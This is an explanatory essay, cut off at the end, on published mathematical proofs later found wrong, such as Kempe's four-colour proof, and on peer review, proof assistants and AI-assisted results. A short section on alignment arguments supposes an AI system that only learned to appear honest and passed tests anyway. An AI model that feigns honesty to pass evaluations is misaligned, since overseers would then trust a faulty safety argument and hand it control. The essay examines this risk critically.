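# Accepted proofs that turned out to be wrong, proof assistants, and trust in long alignment arguments

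## What is a proof, and what does it mean for one to be accepted?

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement follows from other statements that mathematicians already accept. The starting points are a few statements called axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof. Once a statement has a proof it becomes a theorem, and later work builds on it without going through the argument again. This works only if the proofs are right, and some published proofs were wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the mistake. Partly because of such failures, some mathematicians now write proofs in a form that software called a proof assistant can check. AI systems now write many of these proofs.

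### Informal and formal proofs

Nearly every proof in a journal or textbook is an informal proof, which means that its author wrote it for human readers and left routine steps for them to fill in. Here is one, for the fact that the sum of two even whole numbers is even:

1. Let x and y be even, so that x = 2k and y = 2p for some whole numbers k and p.
2. Then x + y = 2k + 2p = 2(k + p).
3. Since k + p is a whole number, x + y is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

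Even this leaves things out. The teaching handout *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even* annotates almost every line of its version with the reason for the step. The word "let" makes x and y arbitrary even numbers, and the result holds for all even numbers only because x and y are arbitrary. The proof needs two letters, k and p, because x and y may be different numbers. The reader also has to know that adding two whole numbers gives a whole number.

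A formal proof leaves none of this to the reader. Harrison (2008) defines it as a proof written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that checking it is usually mechanical. The idea goes back about a century to the mathematician David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a version in which a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ".

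*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook for the widely used proof assistant Lean, contains a formal proof about even numbers. The proof starts from the definition of "IsEven a" as ∃ b, a = 2 * b, which means there is a number b such that a is 2 times b. It then goes as follows.

1. Assume a proof, h1, that a is even, and a proof, h2, that b is even.
2. Unpack h1. This gives a particular number w1, together with a proof, hw1, that a = 2 * w1.
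3. Unpack h2 in the same way, which gives w2 and a proof, hw2, that b = 2 * w2.
4. Put forward w1 + w2 as the number whose double is a + b.
5. Use hw1 and hw2 to rewrite a + b as 2 * w1 + 2 * w2.
6. Use the distributive law to rewrite that as 2 * (w1 + w2), which is the required form.

Every fact in the chain has a name, and a later step can use a fact only by referring to it by name. The distributive law is itself a theorem in Lean's library, so the chain continues down to the basic rules of the system. One step of the informal proof is unnecessary in Lean, where the sum of two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) can only be a natural number. The theorem is also slightly different, because the handout's proof covers all integers, including negative ones, while the Lean proof covers only natural numbers. Either is a fair reading of "the sum of two even numbers is even", and whoever formalizes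 the theorem (rewrites the informal mathematics in the formal language) has to choose between them.

Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article that kept strictly to Hilbert's system. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, explains that authors leave steps out on purpose, because a proof with every detail written down would be too long for other mathematicians to take in. They write "it is easy to see that" and leave the reader to fill in the step. How easy that is depends on who is writing. Greiffenhagen repeats a joke by the mathematician Boas that if Bohnenblust calls something obvious, it is, if Bochner does, you can settle it in half an hour, and if von Neumann does, a genius can prove it in three months. According to the number theorist Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, mathematicians publish convincing arguments that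 somebody could perhaps turn into formal proofs.

### How a proof wins acceptance

A proof is accepted when specialists in its field are willing to rely on the theorem without rechecking the argument. Acceptance takes time. Granville quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that a mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, more confident still when his friends approve, and fully confident only when the learned world agrees. Proofs today gain acceptance in similar stages.

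The author is the first to check a proof and keeps checking it afterwards. One mathematician told Greiffenhagen about finding a serious mistake in the page proofs of a paper that the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* had already accepted. The referee had missed the mistake, and the author withdrew the paper.

Mathematicians next present the proof in talks and post it online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed yet. A talk conveys the plan of a proof but little of the detail. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2) in three one-hour lectures in 1993, after seven years of work. Granville, who was at the conference, recalls that the experts there found the plan feasible. They were ready to believe the proof before seeing a manuscript, largely because Wiles already had several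 major results and no reputation for serious mistakes.

Referees then check the proof, and after that other mathematicians use it, which is when remaining mistakes tend to surface. Someone applies a published theorem, derives something that cannot be true, and traces the error back to its source. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees saw this happen at a blackboard. A doctoral student had checked every computation, but the thesis relied on someone else's published paper, which contained a mistake. A paper that nobody uses is never tested this way. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, allows time for such testing by requiring publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

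A proof can gain acceptance without appearing in a journal, and publication does not guarantee acceptance. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote out the details, and the proof was then accepted. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a central problem in number theory, appeared in a refereed journal in 2021. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, although a committee that excluded him decided to publish the proof. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported a gap that they thought no small change could fix, and most specialists have not accepted the proof.

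In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its library certified it the next day, but nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers, as Fukui (2026) points out in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. Tao (2026) had described this possibility three months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Tao treats verification as one stage among several. After it, someone has to explain the result clearly, other mathematicians have to digest it, and eventually it has to be included in the standard textbooks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been verified but is still at the beginning of the later stages.

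### What a referee checks

A referee is an expert, usually anonymous, whom a journal asks to assess a submission. Greiffenhagen's account of refereeing draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people at publishers, and on 100 technical reports. The most prestigious journals often referee in two steps. Editors first collect quick opinions, often from senior people, on whether the result matters, and only then ask someone, often younger, to check that it is correct. Interviewees estimated that this check takes eight to ten hours on average, though one remembered doing nothing else for six weeks.

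Most editors ask for a single technical report, because reading a proof properly is too much work to do twice. The International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) advises requesting at least three, because referees sometimes make mistakes. Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that normal practice falls well short of this.

Editors expect a referee to be reasonably convinced that the paper is right, but not to guarantee it. The International Mathematical Union places ultimate responsibility for correctness on the authors, and all of Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that authors are mainly responsible. One interviewee put the author's responsibility at 100 per cent and the referee's at 85 per cent. In a small earlier survey by Geist and colleagues, which Greiffenhagen cites, only half of 13 editors expected referees to check every detail.

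Referees mostly look for the overall structure of the argument and work through the steps they would not have known how to do, rather than reading line by line. One referee opened a 70-page paper at page 37, having already thought about the problem and knowing where the difficulty had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, then believed the second part because it was plausible. Granville spent weeks on a 104-page submission and still did not feel obliged to check everything, because he trusted the authors' technical skill. An author's record affects how closely a referee reads, so a recent PhD will usually get a stricter reading than an established mathematician.

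Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. Far more often, they cannot follow a step in the proof. The author then writes a fuller explanation, which usually resolves the problem. Occasionally the referee cannot point to an error, but the author cannot make the step convincing, and the paper's status remains unresolved. Even so, almost everyone Greiffenhagen spoke to trusted a refereed paper more than a preprint. One said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty".

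### Three outcomes when someone finds a flaw

Some flaws in a proof are more serious than others. Suppose the proof about even numbers didn't mention that k + p is a whole number. That would be a gap, a step without a justification, but any reader could supply the missing line, and the proof would still be valid.

Suppose instead that the author uses one letter for both numbers and writes x = 2k and y = 2k. Then x + y = 4k, which is even, but the argument covers only the case where x and y are equal. This proof fails, but the theorem is true and has another proof, so the mistake is a repairable error.

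Suppose the same author notices that 4k is a multiple of four and concludes that the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of four. This theorem is false, since 2 + 4 = 6, so its proof cannot be repaired.

Research mathematics has examples of each. While refereeing Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Nick Katz emailed him a stream of questions. Wiles could answer nearly all of them immediately, but one exposed a gap that Katz had missed earlier when he attended lectures on the proof. Wiles and Richard Taylor filled the gap about a year later, and the completed proof appeared in 1995. By Granville's account, Wiles tried modest changes first and then more drastic ones, always within the same overall plan, so the case is close to the border between a filled gap and a repairable error.

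Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim's 2003 preprint contains a clearer example of a repairable error. They announced that, however small a fraction one chooses, infinitely many gaps between neighbouring primes are smaller than that fraction of the average gap. Granville and a colleague, Soundararajan, pushed the method further and seemed to prove that infinitely many gaps are no larger than 16. This was suspiciously close to the twin prime conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, so they checked their steps and found a counterexample to one of the preprint's lemmas, the smaller results on which a main theorem rests. The theorem was still true, and Goldston and Yildirim found a correct proof with János Pintz. Later work went much further and showed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246.

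In 2017, *Topology and its Applications* retracted a 2002 paper by Daniel Biss, with a notice stating that its definitions were ambiguous and that "most results are false".

When someone first finds a flaw, it may be impossible to tell which of these it will be. Greiffenhagen quotes a referee who wrote of a gap, "I don't know how serious it is". Some gaps stay open. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. It showed that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but it needed the stronger claim that they never take a square value. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Fukui has no proof of the stronger claim, so the manuscript does not settle the question about magic squares.

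### Alignment arguments

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, and an alignment argument is a chain of reasoning meant to show that a particular system will do so. Such an argument might run like this: training rewarded the system for honest answers; a system that had only learned to appear honest would have slipped up in certain tests; this one did not; the situations it will meet in use are enough like the tests; therefore it will be honest in use. Someone might compare this with a long proof because a single bad step can leave the conclusion without support. Both may also have few competent readers. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees guessed that for some papers "maybe five people in the world" can read through all the details, and an argument about the inner workings of a large AI system might have few more. A mistake could have serious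 consequences in both cases. Mathematicians can lose years of work built on a false theorem, and people who trust a faulty alignment argument may put a system in charge of things they would otherwise not have let it control.

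## How did a wrong proof of the four-colour theorem stand for eleven years?

Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem failed because of one bad step. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet or a globe so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Countries are neighbours when they share a stretch of border, so Utah and New Mexico, which meet only at a point, may have the same colour. Every country must also be in one piece. Some maps need all four colours, such as a map of Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany, because each borders the other three.

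Francis Guthrie, a former student of the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan, suggested in 1852 that four colours are enough to colour any map. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, De Morgan could not prove it and passed the question on to others. In June 1878 Arthur Cayley, then at the height of his influence, asked the London Mathematical Society whether anyone had found a proof. Kempe, a barrister who had studied under Cayley at Cambridge, announced a proof in *Nature* in July 1879, and the *American Journal of Mathematics* published it in full.

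### Kempe's plan

Kempe described a procedure for colouring any map. In *Percy John Heawood*, Dirac (1963) restates it as an argument by contradiction. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries. Kempe tried to show that four are enough for this map too, which would mean that no map needs five.

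He began by showing that some country has at most five neighbours. This follows from a formula of Euler's, which Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, gives as:

countries + meeting points = borders + 2

A border here is the line from one meeting point to the next. Cayley had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at each point. Every border has two ends, so such a map has two-thirds as many meeting points as borders. If every country had six or more borders, there would be at most a third as many countries as borders, because each border separates two countries. The total number of countries and meeting points would then be at most the number of borders, but by Euler's formula it is two more. So at least one country has five neighbours or fewer.

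Kempe covered that country, X, with a patch and extended the surrounding borders until they met at a point on the patch. The new map has one country fewer, so four colours are enough for it. He coloured it and then removed the patch, which left every country except X with a colour. If X's neighbours have only three colours between them, X can have the fourth. This always works when X has three neighbours or fewer. When X has four or five, they may have all four colours between them, and then some of the colours have to change.

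### Four neighbours

Kempe's method of recolouring countries is still used. It starts with two colours, say red and green, and a country that has one of them. That country's red-green chain consists of every country you can reach from it by crossing borders while staying on red and green countries. Mathematicians now call this a Kempe chain. You can swap red and green throughout one chain without giving any two neighbours the same colour. Neighbours inside the chain still differ, and any outside country that borders the chain must be blue or yellow, since a red or green one would belong to the chain.

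Suppose that X has four neighbours, which are, in order round X, A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow).

- If A and C are in different red-green chains, swap the colours in A's chain. A turns green, C stays green, and X can be red.
- If A and C are in the same red-green chain, a path of red and green countries connects them. Together with X, this path forms a closed ring with B on one side and D on the other. B's blue-yellow chain cannot cross the ring, so it does not contain D. Swap the colours in B's chain. B turns yellow, D stays yellow, and X can be blue.

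This argument is correct, so the smallest map that needs five colours, if there were one, could not contain a country with four neighbours.

### Five neighbours

Now let X have five neighbours, again in order: A (red), B (blue), C (green), D (yellow) and E (blue). Sipka (2002) goes through Kempe's cases in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. If A and C are in different red-green chains, Kempe can validly swap the two colours in A's chain, which turns A green and lets X be red. If A and D are in different red-yellow chains, he can validly swap the two colours in A's chain, which turns A yellow and again lets X be red.

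In the remaining maps, a red-green path connects A to C and a red-yellow path connects A to D. Here Kempe tried to free blue, which meant recolouring both B and E.

1. The red-green path and X form a ring that separates B from D and E. B's blue-yellow chain therefore does not contain D. Swapping blue and yellow in B's chain turns B yellow and leaves D yellow.
2. The red-yellow path and X form a ring that separates E from B and C. E's blue-green chain therefore does not contain C. Swapping blue and green in E's chain turns E green and leaves C green.

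X's neighbours would now be red, yellow, green, yellow and green, and X could be blue.

Each swap is valid by itself but leaves X with a blue neighbour, so Kempe needed both, and he justified both from the original colouring. But the blue-yellow swap turns some yellow countries blue, and these may include countries on the red-yellow path that kept E's chain away from C. B's chain can reach that path even though the red-green ring shuts it in. The ring and the path both contain red countries, so they can cross at one, and part of the path can then lie on B's side of the ring. This cannot happen with four neighbours, because the ring is red and green and the only swap changes blue and yellow.

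### Heawood's map and a smaller one

Percy Heawood, a lecturer in Durham, published a map in 1890 on which the double swap fails. The map has a country with five neighbours, and both paths are present. B's chain and E's chain touch where a yellow country in one borders a green country in the other, so doing both swaps turns both countries blue. Dirac quotes Heawood as writing that "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail".

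A smaller map is enough to show the error. ETSU's *Supplement. The Four-Color Theorem*, a set of university course notes, works through one from Bondy and Murty's graph theory textbook, in which the two paths again cross at a red country. The proof fails in the same way on the map in the following table, which has nine countries and is small enough to check by hand.

| Country | Neighbours | Colour at the start | Colour after both swaps |
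|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C, D, E | none | none |
| A | X, B, E, P, Q | red | red |
| B | X, A, C, P | blue | yellow |
| C | X, B, D, P, R | green | green |
| D | X, C, E, Q, R | yellow | yellow |
| E | X, A, D, Q | blue | green |
| P | A, B, C, Q, R | yellow | blue |
| Q | A, D, E, P, R | green | blue |
| R | C, D, P, Q | red | red |

The red-green path from A to C goes through Q and R, and the red-yellow path from A to D goes through P and R, so they cross at R. B's blue-yellow chain consists of B and P, and E's blue-green chain consists of E and Q. After both swaps, none of X's neighbours is blue, but P and Q are both blue and share a border.

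Making the swaps one after the other does not help. Swapping B's chain turns P blue, which breaks the red-yellow path from A to D. E's blue-green chain then runs from E through Q and P to C. Swapping that chain turns E green but C blue, so X still has neighbours of all four colours. Starting with E's chain causes the same problem at D.

Four colours are enough for this map. X and P can be blue, A and D red, B, E and R green, and C and Q yellow. Kempe's method fails to find this colouring from where it starts. Heawood's map also exposed a flaw in the proof without disproving the theorem, and after 1890 nobody knew whether the theorem was true.

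### What Heawood saved

In the same paper, Heawood proved that five colours are always enough. Dirac gives the argument:

1. Take a map with as few countries as possible among those that need six colours. By Euler's formula some country X has at most five neighbours, and it must have exactly five, because with fewer there would be a colour to spare.
2. Five countries on a flat map cannot all border one another, so two of X's neighbours do not share a border.
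3. Merge those two neighbours and X into one country. The new map is smaller, so five colours are enough for it.
4. Separate the three countries again and let the two neighbours keep the colour of the merged country. X's five neighbours now use at most four colours, which leaves one for X.

*The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (Rutherford, 2026) sets out a proof that also uses Kempe's chains, but with five colours. X then has no colour available only if its five neighbours all have different colours. A single swap changes one neighbour's colour and frees the old one for X, so there is no second swap to interfere with the first.

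Kempe's general plan survived too. Wilson describes the plan as finding a list of arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them, but the smallest map needing five colours can contain none. Kempe's list was a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, and his argument failed only for the last. Later mathematicians replaced that entry with larger arrangements, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a list with the help of a computer. So Kempe's error was repairable, although the repair came 86 years after Heawood's paper. Appel and Haken wrote in 1989 that Kempe's argument was "extremely clever" and contained most of the ideas behind the eventual proof.

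### Who had accepted the proof

Kempe's proof had qualified readers. *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem* (Crilly, 2005) reports that Cayley encouraged Kempe to publish, and Wilson adds that Cayley's friend J. J. Sylvester commissioned the paper for the *American Journal of Mathematics*. William Story read it before publication and made some simplifications. In November 1879 Story presented the proof to the Scientific Association of Johns Hopkins University. The audience included the logician Charles Peirce, who had tried to prove the theorem himself in the 1860s. Kempe then published two simplified versions, one of them in *Nature* in February 1880. According to ETSU, he corrected some minor errors in the original but not the fatal one.

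How much the proof helped Kempe's reputation is less clear. MacTutor mentions the proof's great acclaim and, immediately afterwards, his election to the Royal Society. He was nominated in November 1879, four months after the proof was announced in *Nature*. But he was already known for his work on mechanical linkages, including a celebrated 1877 memoir, *How to Draw a Straight Line*, so his election is weak evidence of what the Society's members thought of the proof.

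After Heawood's paper appeared, Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said that he could not correct it. The error did him little harm. He was president of the society from 1892 to 1894, according to MacTutor's *Kempe, Sir Alfred Bray*. News of the refutation spread slowly. The Belgian mathematician Charles de la Vallée Poussin pointed out the error again in 1896, apparently without knowing that Heawood had done so.

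### Tait's proof

For most of those eleven years the theorem seemed to have a second proof. Peter Guthrie Tait, the professor of natural philosophy at Edinburgh, had become interested in the problem through one of Kempe's later versions. In *Remarks on the previous Communication*, Tait (1880) says he had recently given several long proofs. He thought they were more than enough to establish the theorem but gave little insight into it, and he made a similar remark about Kempe's proof. He withdrew his own proofs in favour of a different approach.

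Tait coloured the borders instead of the countries. If the four country colours are numbered 1 to 4, a border gets colour *a* if it separates 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, *b* if it separates 1 from 3 or 2 from 4, and *c* if it separates 1 from 4 or 2 from 3. Three countries with different numbers come together at each meeting point, so the three borders there get different colours. Conversely, any such colouring of the borders gives a colouring of the countries. The four-colour theorem is therefore equivalent to a statement about colouring borders with three colours. This equivalence is correct, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Petersen graph* credits it to Tait.

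To find the three-colouring, Tait relied on a closed route along the borders that visits every meeting point exactly once. If a map has such a route, the borders along it can alternate between *a* and *b*, because the number of meeting points is always even, and all the remaining borders can be *c*. Wolfram's *Four-Color Maps* turns this into a colouring of the countries step by step, but a shorter argument also shows that four colours are enough. The route divides the map into an inside and an outside. All the meeting points are on the route, so the remaining borders on the inside run from one point on the route to another without touching one another, and two colours are enough for the countries there. Two more colours are enough for the outside.

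But Tait had not proved that every map has a route like this. According to World Possible's *Four color theorem*, the Danish mathematician Julius Petersen refuted his proof in 1891, so this proof also lasted eleven years. Tait had claimed that three colours are enough for the lines of any network with an even number of points and three lines meeting at each, unless a single line connects an odd number of points to the rest. The network now called the Petersen graph has ten points and no such connecting line, yet its lines need more than three colours. It also has no closed route through all ten points. TU Eindhoven's references for the graph include an 1898 note by Petersen on "Tait's theorem".

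The Petersen graph cannot be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing, so it does not come from a map. It showed that Tait's claim was too general, but the claim might still have held for maps. Tait's assumption lasted 66 years, until William Tutte found a map in 1946 with 46 meeting points and no closed route through all of them. The smallest such map has 38, according to MathWorld's *Tait's Hamiltonian Graph Conjecture*. Tutte's map could not be a counterexample to the four-colour theorem itself, because by Euler's formula it has 25 countries, and Philip Franklin had proved in 1922 that four colours are enough for every map of that size.

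### Why nobody noticed

The four-colour theorem is true, so nobody could expose the mistake in Kempe's proof by finding a map that needed five colours or by deriving something impossible from the theorem. Mapmakers had no reason to test it either. Sipka reports that Kenneth May sampled atlases in the Library of Congress in the early 1960s and found very few maps that used only four colours, and most of those needed only three.

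Someone could discover the flaw only by reading the five-neighbour case closely or by trying the method on a map on which it fails. The method was explicit enough to try. Hutchinson and Wagon (1998), in *Kempe Revisited*, present it as a practical recipe in which one numbers the districts one by one, always choosing a district that shares fewer than six borders with unnumbered ones, then colours them in reverse order, rearranging colours where necessary. This works on many maps. Sipka illustrates the double swap with a map on which it succeeds as Kempe expected, and a reader who had tried only that map would have been reassured.

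Kempe's paper did not help readers find a map that would expose the error. Sipka points out that its sixteen diagrams are relatively simple and mostly illustrate definitions. None of them shows the argument applied to a complicated map, and the argument itself is almost entirely in prose. Sipka suggests that this may be why the error went unnoticed. That is a reasonable guess from the text, but no reader of the time is on record as saying so.

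Tait's work may have added to the false confidence. Anyone who believed both flawed proofs had two apparently separate reasons to believe the theorem. But Tait's closed routes had nothing to do with Kempe's chains, so the fact that both proofs reached the same conclusion was no check on Kempe's double swap. When Tait commented on Kempe's proof, he discussed how much it explained and raised no doubt about its validity.

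We don't know how carefully anyone read the five-neighbour case. Story must have worked through at least part of the paper to simplify it, but he may not have checked this step. There is even less evidence about Cayley, who Dirac notes raised the problem in 1878 and did not raise it again. Dirac says only that the proof "appears to have been accepted", and Heawood was similarly cautious when he called it "the now apparently recognised proof". Some people were still looking for a proof. *On a Supposed Solution of the "Four-Colour Problems"* reports that the *Journal of Education* printed a supposed solution by Frederick Temple, later Archbishop of Canterbury, in June 1889. The eleven years are therefore the time before anyone published an objection, and very few people may have checked the full proof during them. A careful reader could have found the error, since Heawood and de la Vallée Poussin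 seem to have found it independently, Heawood in his first published paper.

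## When a prominent mathematician's proof fails, does the theorem survive?

The theorem often survives, as the four-colour theorem did, but some famous theorems turned out to be false after decades of use, and others are still unresolved. Several people published wrong proofs of the Jacobian conjecture. In July 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system showed that it is false in three or more variables, but it is still open in two.

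### Theorems that survived

In 1910 Max Dehn published a lemma about discs in three-dimensional space, which can be pictured as soap films stretched across a closed loop of wire. If a film passes through itself, but not close to the wire, then the same wire also bounds a film that doesn't cross itself. One consequence is an algebraic test for whether a knot can be untied.

Dehn tried to remove the crossings by cutting the film along a curve where two sheets meet and rejoining the edges differently, which should have left a simpler film each time. Hellmuth Kneser, who needed the lemma for his own work, noticed in 1929 that Dehn's argument did not cover every pattern of crossings. Nobody knew whether the lemma was true until Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved it in 1957. He lifted the film through a tower of larger spaces until he reached one where he could replace it with a film without crossings.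 Then he came back down one level at a time, removing the simple crossings that reappeared.

Henri Dulac's 1923 theorem went unchallenged for longer. It concerns a point that moves in the plane with a velocity given by two polynomials in its coordinates. Such a system may have limit cycles, which are isolated closed loops that nearby paths spiral towards or away from. Dulac claimed that every such system has only finitely many.

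The difficult case is an infinite sequence of loops closing in on some limiting figure. Start a path at a small distance x from the figure, follow it once round, and call its new distance r(x). The path is a closed loop exactly when r(x) = x. Dulac approximated r by a series. If the series is anything other than x itself, then r(x) = x has only finitely many solutions near zero. If the series is exactly x, Dulac concluded that r(x) = x for every small x, so that all the nearby paths are closed and none of them is isolated. But a series of this kind does not determine the function. For example,

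r(x) = x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x)

has the same series, because e^(−1/x) shrinks faster than any power of x. Yet r(x) equals x only at the points 1/π, 1/2π, 1/3π and so on, which are infinitely many and isolated. Dulac had given no reason why a polynomial system could not behave like this.

Yulij Ilyashenko found the gap in Dulac's proof in 1981, after 58 years. He and Jean Écalle then published separate book-length proofs of the theorem in the early 1990s. In 2024 Melvin Yeung reported a gap in Ilyashenko's proof. The objection does not apply to Écalle's proof, which uses different methods. Dulac's claim has therefore survived with one unchallenged proof, but it is less secure than Dehn's.

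Vladimir Voevodsky's main theorems survived the failure of a key lemma. Voevodsky won the Fields Medal in 2002 for work on motivic cohomology, which adapts methods for studying shapes to polynomial equations. Part of that work depended on a paper he had written in the early 1990s. In a 2014 essay he recalled lecturing on it in Princeton in 1999 and 2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that his proof of the lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006, after mathematicians had been using the paper for years. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, the corrected argument led to all the same important theorems.

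### Theorems that were false

Voevodsky's other serious mistake ended differently. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about describing spaces with algebra. The algebra records a space's points, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, and so on without end. They claimed that a fairly rigid kind of algebra, in which the rules for combining paths hold exactly, can capture the essential shape of every space.

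In 1998, Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample, the ordinary sphere. By Voevodsky's account, Simpson had not shown which step of the 1991 paper was wrong, so the mistake could have been in the paper or in Simpson's own argument. Voevodsky still believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He told Nautilus that he and Kapranov had proved the statement in all the difficult cases, but that it was false in the simple one, which they "never bothered to check." He then added a warning to the paper's entry in his list of publications.

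In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a positive answer to David Hilbert's twenty-first problem, and it stood for 81 years. The problem is about linear differential equations with singular points, where the coefficients become infinite. If you follow the solutions once around a singular point, they return as different combinations of themselves, and a matrix describes the change. Hilbert asked for a proof that, for any choice of points and compatible matrices, some system of equations has exactly those singular points and matrices, with only Fuchsian singularities, the mildest kind.

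Plemelj first built a system with the right matrices and a slightly weaker condition on the singularities. He then changed variables to make all the singularities Fuchsian. This step works if at least one of the matrices can be put in diagonal form, but Plemelj didn't require that. Several mathematicians noticed the gap in the early 1980s. The theorem could still have been true, and it is true for systems of two equations. In 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh found a set of matrices, for three equations and four singular points, that no Fuchsian system can have.

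Wilhelm Grunwald's theorem of 1933 is easier to test, because it fails for a small whole number. Grunwald was studying how to build number systems with prescribed behavior at chosen primes. In its simplest form, his theorem says that if a whole number is an n-th power modulo every prime, with at most finitely many exceptions, then it is an n-th power. (Working modulo a prime p means keeping only the remainder after division by p.) George Whaples published a second proof in 1942, which was also wrong. In 1948 Shianghao Wang, then a student at Princeton, refuted the theorem with the counterexample 16 for n = 8.

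To see that 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime, start from the factorization

x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2)

1. If 2 is a square modulo p, say r² = 2, then r⁸ = 2⁴ = 16.
2. If −2 is a square modulo p, say r² = −2, then r⁸ = (−2)⁴ = 16.
3. If −1 is a square modulo p, say r² = −1, then (1 + r)² = 2r, so (1 + r)⁴ = −4 and (1 + r)⁸ = 16.
4. At least one of these always happens. Modulo an odd prime, the product of two non-squares is a square, so if −1 and 2 are both non-squares, then −2 is a square.

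The first six odd primes give:

| p | A square modulo p | x | Remainder of x⁸ | Remainder of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 = 1² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 = 2² | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 = 3² | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | −2 = 3² | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 13 | −1 = 5² | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 17 | 2 = 6² | 6 | 16 | 16 |

But the only real numbers whose eighth power is 16 are √2 and −√2, and both are irrational. So 16 passes Grunwald's test at every odd prime but isn't the eighth power of a rational number.

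The exceptions occur only when n is a multiple of 8, and Wang later proved a corrected theorem with the exact conditions for them. The best-known application of Grunwald's theorem, in the classification of certain algebras, needs only a weaker version, which is true. Mathematicians now call the corrected result the Grunwald–Wang theorem, so a reader of a modern textbook might count this as a theorem that survived.

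### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns n numbers into n new numbers by polynomial formulas. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map can be undone locally, because nearby points have different images. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone by polynomial formulas, so no two points have the same image. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with constant derivative a has the form ax + b.

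Mathematicians usually trace the Jacobian conjecture to Ott-Heinrich Keller, who posed it as a question in 1939. Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, found that Ludwig Kraus had published the two-variable statement as a theorem in 1884. Kraus took a map (p, q) of x and y, held p fixed, and treated x as a function of the value of q. If the map cannot be undone, this function has several values for the same q. Kraus tried to show that these values never merge or change places, which would mean there is only one.

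This works where x stays finite, because the condition on the determinant makes a certain derivative non-zero. Kraus then used the same argument where x goes to infinity. He substituted x = 1/sᵐ, so that s is zero at infinity, and used the derivative of x at s = 0, which does not exist. The flaw was first recorded 141 years later, but the delay is little evidence that it was hard to see, since people working on the conjecture had overlooked the paper. According to Rodríguez Díaz, behaviour at infinity is still the main obstacle to proving the two-variable case by geometry.

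Gwern Branwen's online survey of mathematical mistakes, *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* (2012), quotes a commenter who says that Beniamino Segre published three wrong proofs. The commenter adds that Claude Chevalley reviewed another wrong proof in the 1950s and thought it was correct.

In 2022, *Archiv der Mathematik* published a proof of the two-variable case by Wolfgang Bartenwerfer. He planned to assume that a counterexample exists and count the solutions of the same pair of equations in two ways, which would give two different answers. To get one of the counts, he split the equations into k smaller systems and claimed that each had the same number of solutions. Brzostowski and Krasiński (2023), in *A note on the paper "The Cremona problem in dimension 2"*, proved that at least one of those systems has no solutions, so the total is wrong and the contradiction disappears. They also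 found an earlier unjustified inference, but it was harmless because a later part of the argument rules out the case Bartenwerfer had missed. They concluded that nobody could repair the proof along the same lines.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the map out in full. With u = 1 + xy and v = 4 + 3xy as abbreviations, it sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

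- f₁ = u³z + y²uv
- f₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²v
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

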